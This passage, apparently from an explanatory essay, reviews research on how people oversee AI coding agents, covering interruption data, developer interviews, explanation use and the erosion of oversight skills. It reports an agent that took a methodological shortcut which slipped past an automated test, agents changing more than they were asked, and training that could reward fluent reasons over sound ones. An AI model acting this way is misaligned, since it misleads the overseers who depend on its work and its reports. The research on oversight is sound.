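Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Many casual users and people who disliked the product would never have reached that number. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may only reflect people changing a setting they had never wanted.

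Most interruptions seem meant to get the work done rather than to prevent harm. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' respondents most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. An interruption rate therefore counts both stopping the agent and redirecting it, and an explanation that made the agent's approach clearer might raise the rate without affecting safety.

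Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped itself to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, usually to offer a choice of approaches, collect test results or clarify a vague request. In the case of the roofing invoice, such a pause could help more than a stop button, because the agent would have told the bookkeeper about the new account number without anyone having to notice it first. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

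### What overseers do with explanations

Usage records show which button people pressed, but not whether they read anything first. Interviews and fieldwork give better evidence of whether they did. Three recent works on the subject share a co-author, Samir Passi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on 17 experienced developers' accounts of how they supervised programming agents in mid-2025. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did usually skimmed it. Many relied on the agent's plan instead, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, although a plan can't establish this.

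The developers were not necessarily negligent, because they tended to give agents small tasks and check the finished code, so watching each step was less important. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or gained confidence when two agents agreed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and most had generous resources, so other overseers may have worse habits or less time.

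The developers most needed explanations when they were working with an unfamiliar library or programming language, but that was also when explanations were hardest to use. They tended to accept what the agent told them because they had no way to judge it, an everyday case of the problem in Christiano's particle accelerator example.

Stopping the agent did not always mean rejecting its work. One developer, who found that an agent rarely recovered when corrected halfway through a task, would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. In a company's records, this would look much like a rejection.

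*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only by reviewing what the agent had done, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An overseer who judged the agent only by its answer would have had no reason to stop it.

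But reviewing the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agents to summarise their reasons would be quicker, but Passi and Singh consider an agent's own account a poor substitute for an audit.

The laboratory had a better shortcut for some tasks. When an agent analysed how a fly walks, the lead researcher looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Like the highlighted route through a maze wall, the plot made one kind of mistake easy to spot, but it would still look right if the agent's labels were off by a single video frame. Passi and Singh did not count how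 often the scientists overruled an agent, so the case illustrates what a useful explanation might look like but does not show that it changes how often people intervene.

### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. For example, a bookkeeper who approves an agent's payments for two years may lose the ability to spot a forged invoice.

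Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would not be enough to prevent this, because using an explanation requires the same critical thinking that is declining. Explanations can also be wrong or increase misplaced trust. The researchers accept that better tools are part of the solution, but they also want breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, which may include whether users approve an agent's work. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward fluent reasons instead of good ones. Overseers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would approve a dangerous command 86% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

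Their paper is an argument based on earlier research and has no new data on people who oversee agents for months or years. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within single sessions, so it could reflect boredom that passes after a night's sleep. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how long the damage lasts.

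Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations measure the decline in scrutiny. An employer could track whether people spend less time on each review, or disagree with the agent less often, a measure they adapt from research on clinicians who receive repeated alerts. But people also disagree less when an agent improves. Planting known errors among the real work would show whether people have become less careful, since a bookkeeper who disagrees less only because the agent has improved should still catch a fraudulent invoice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them.
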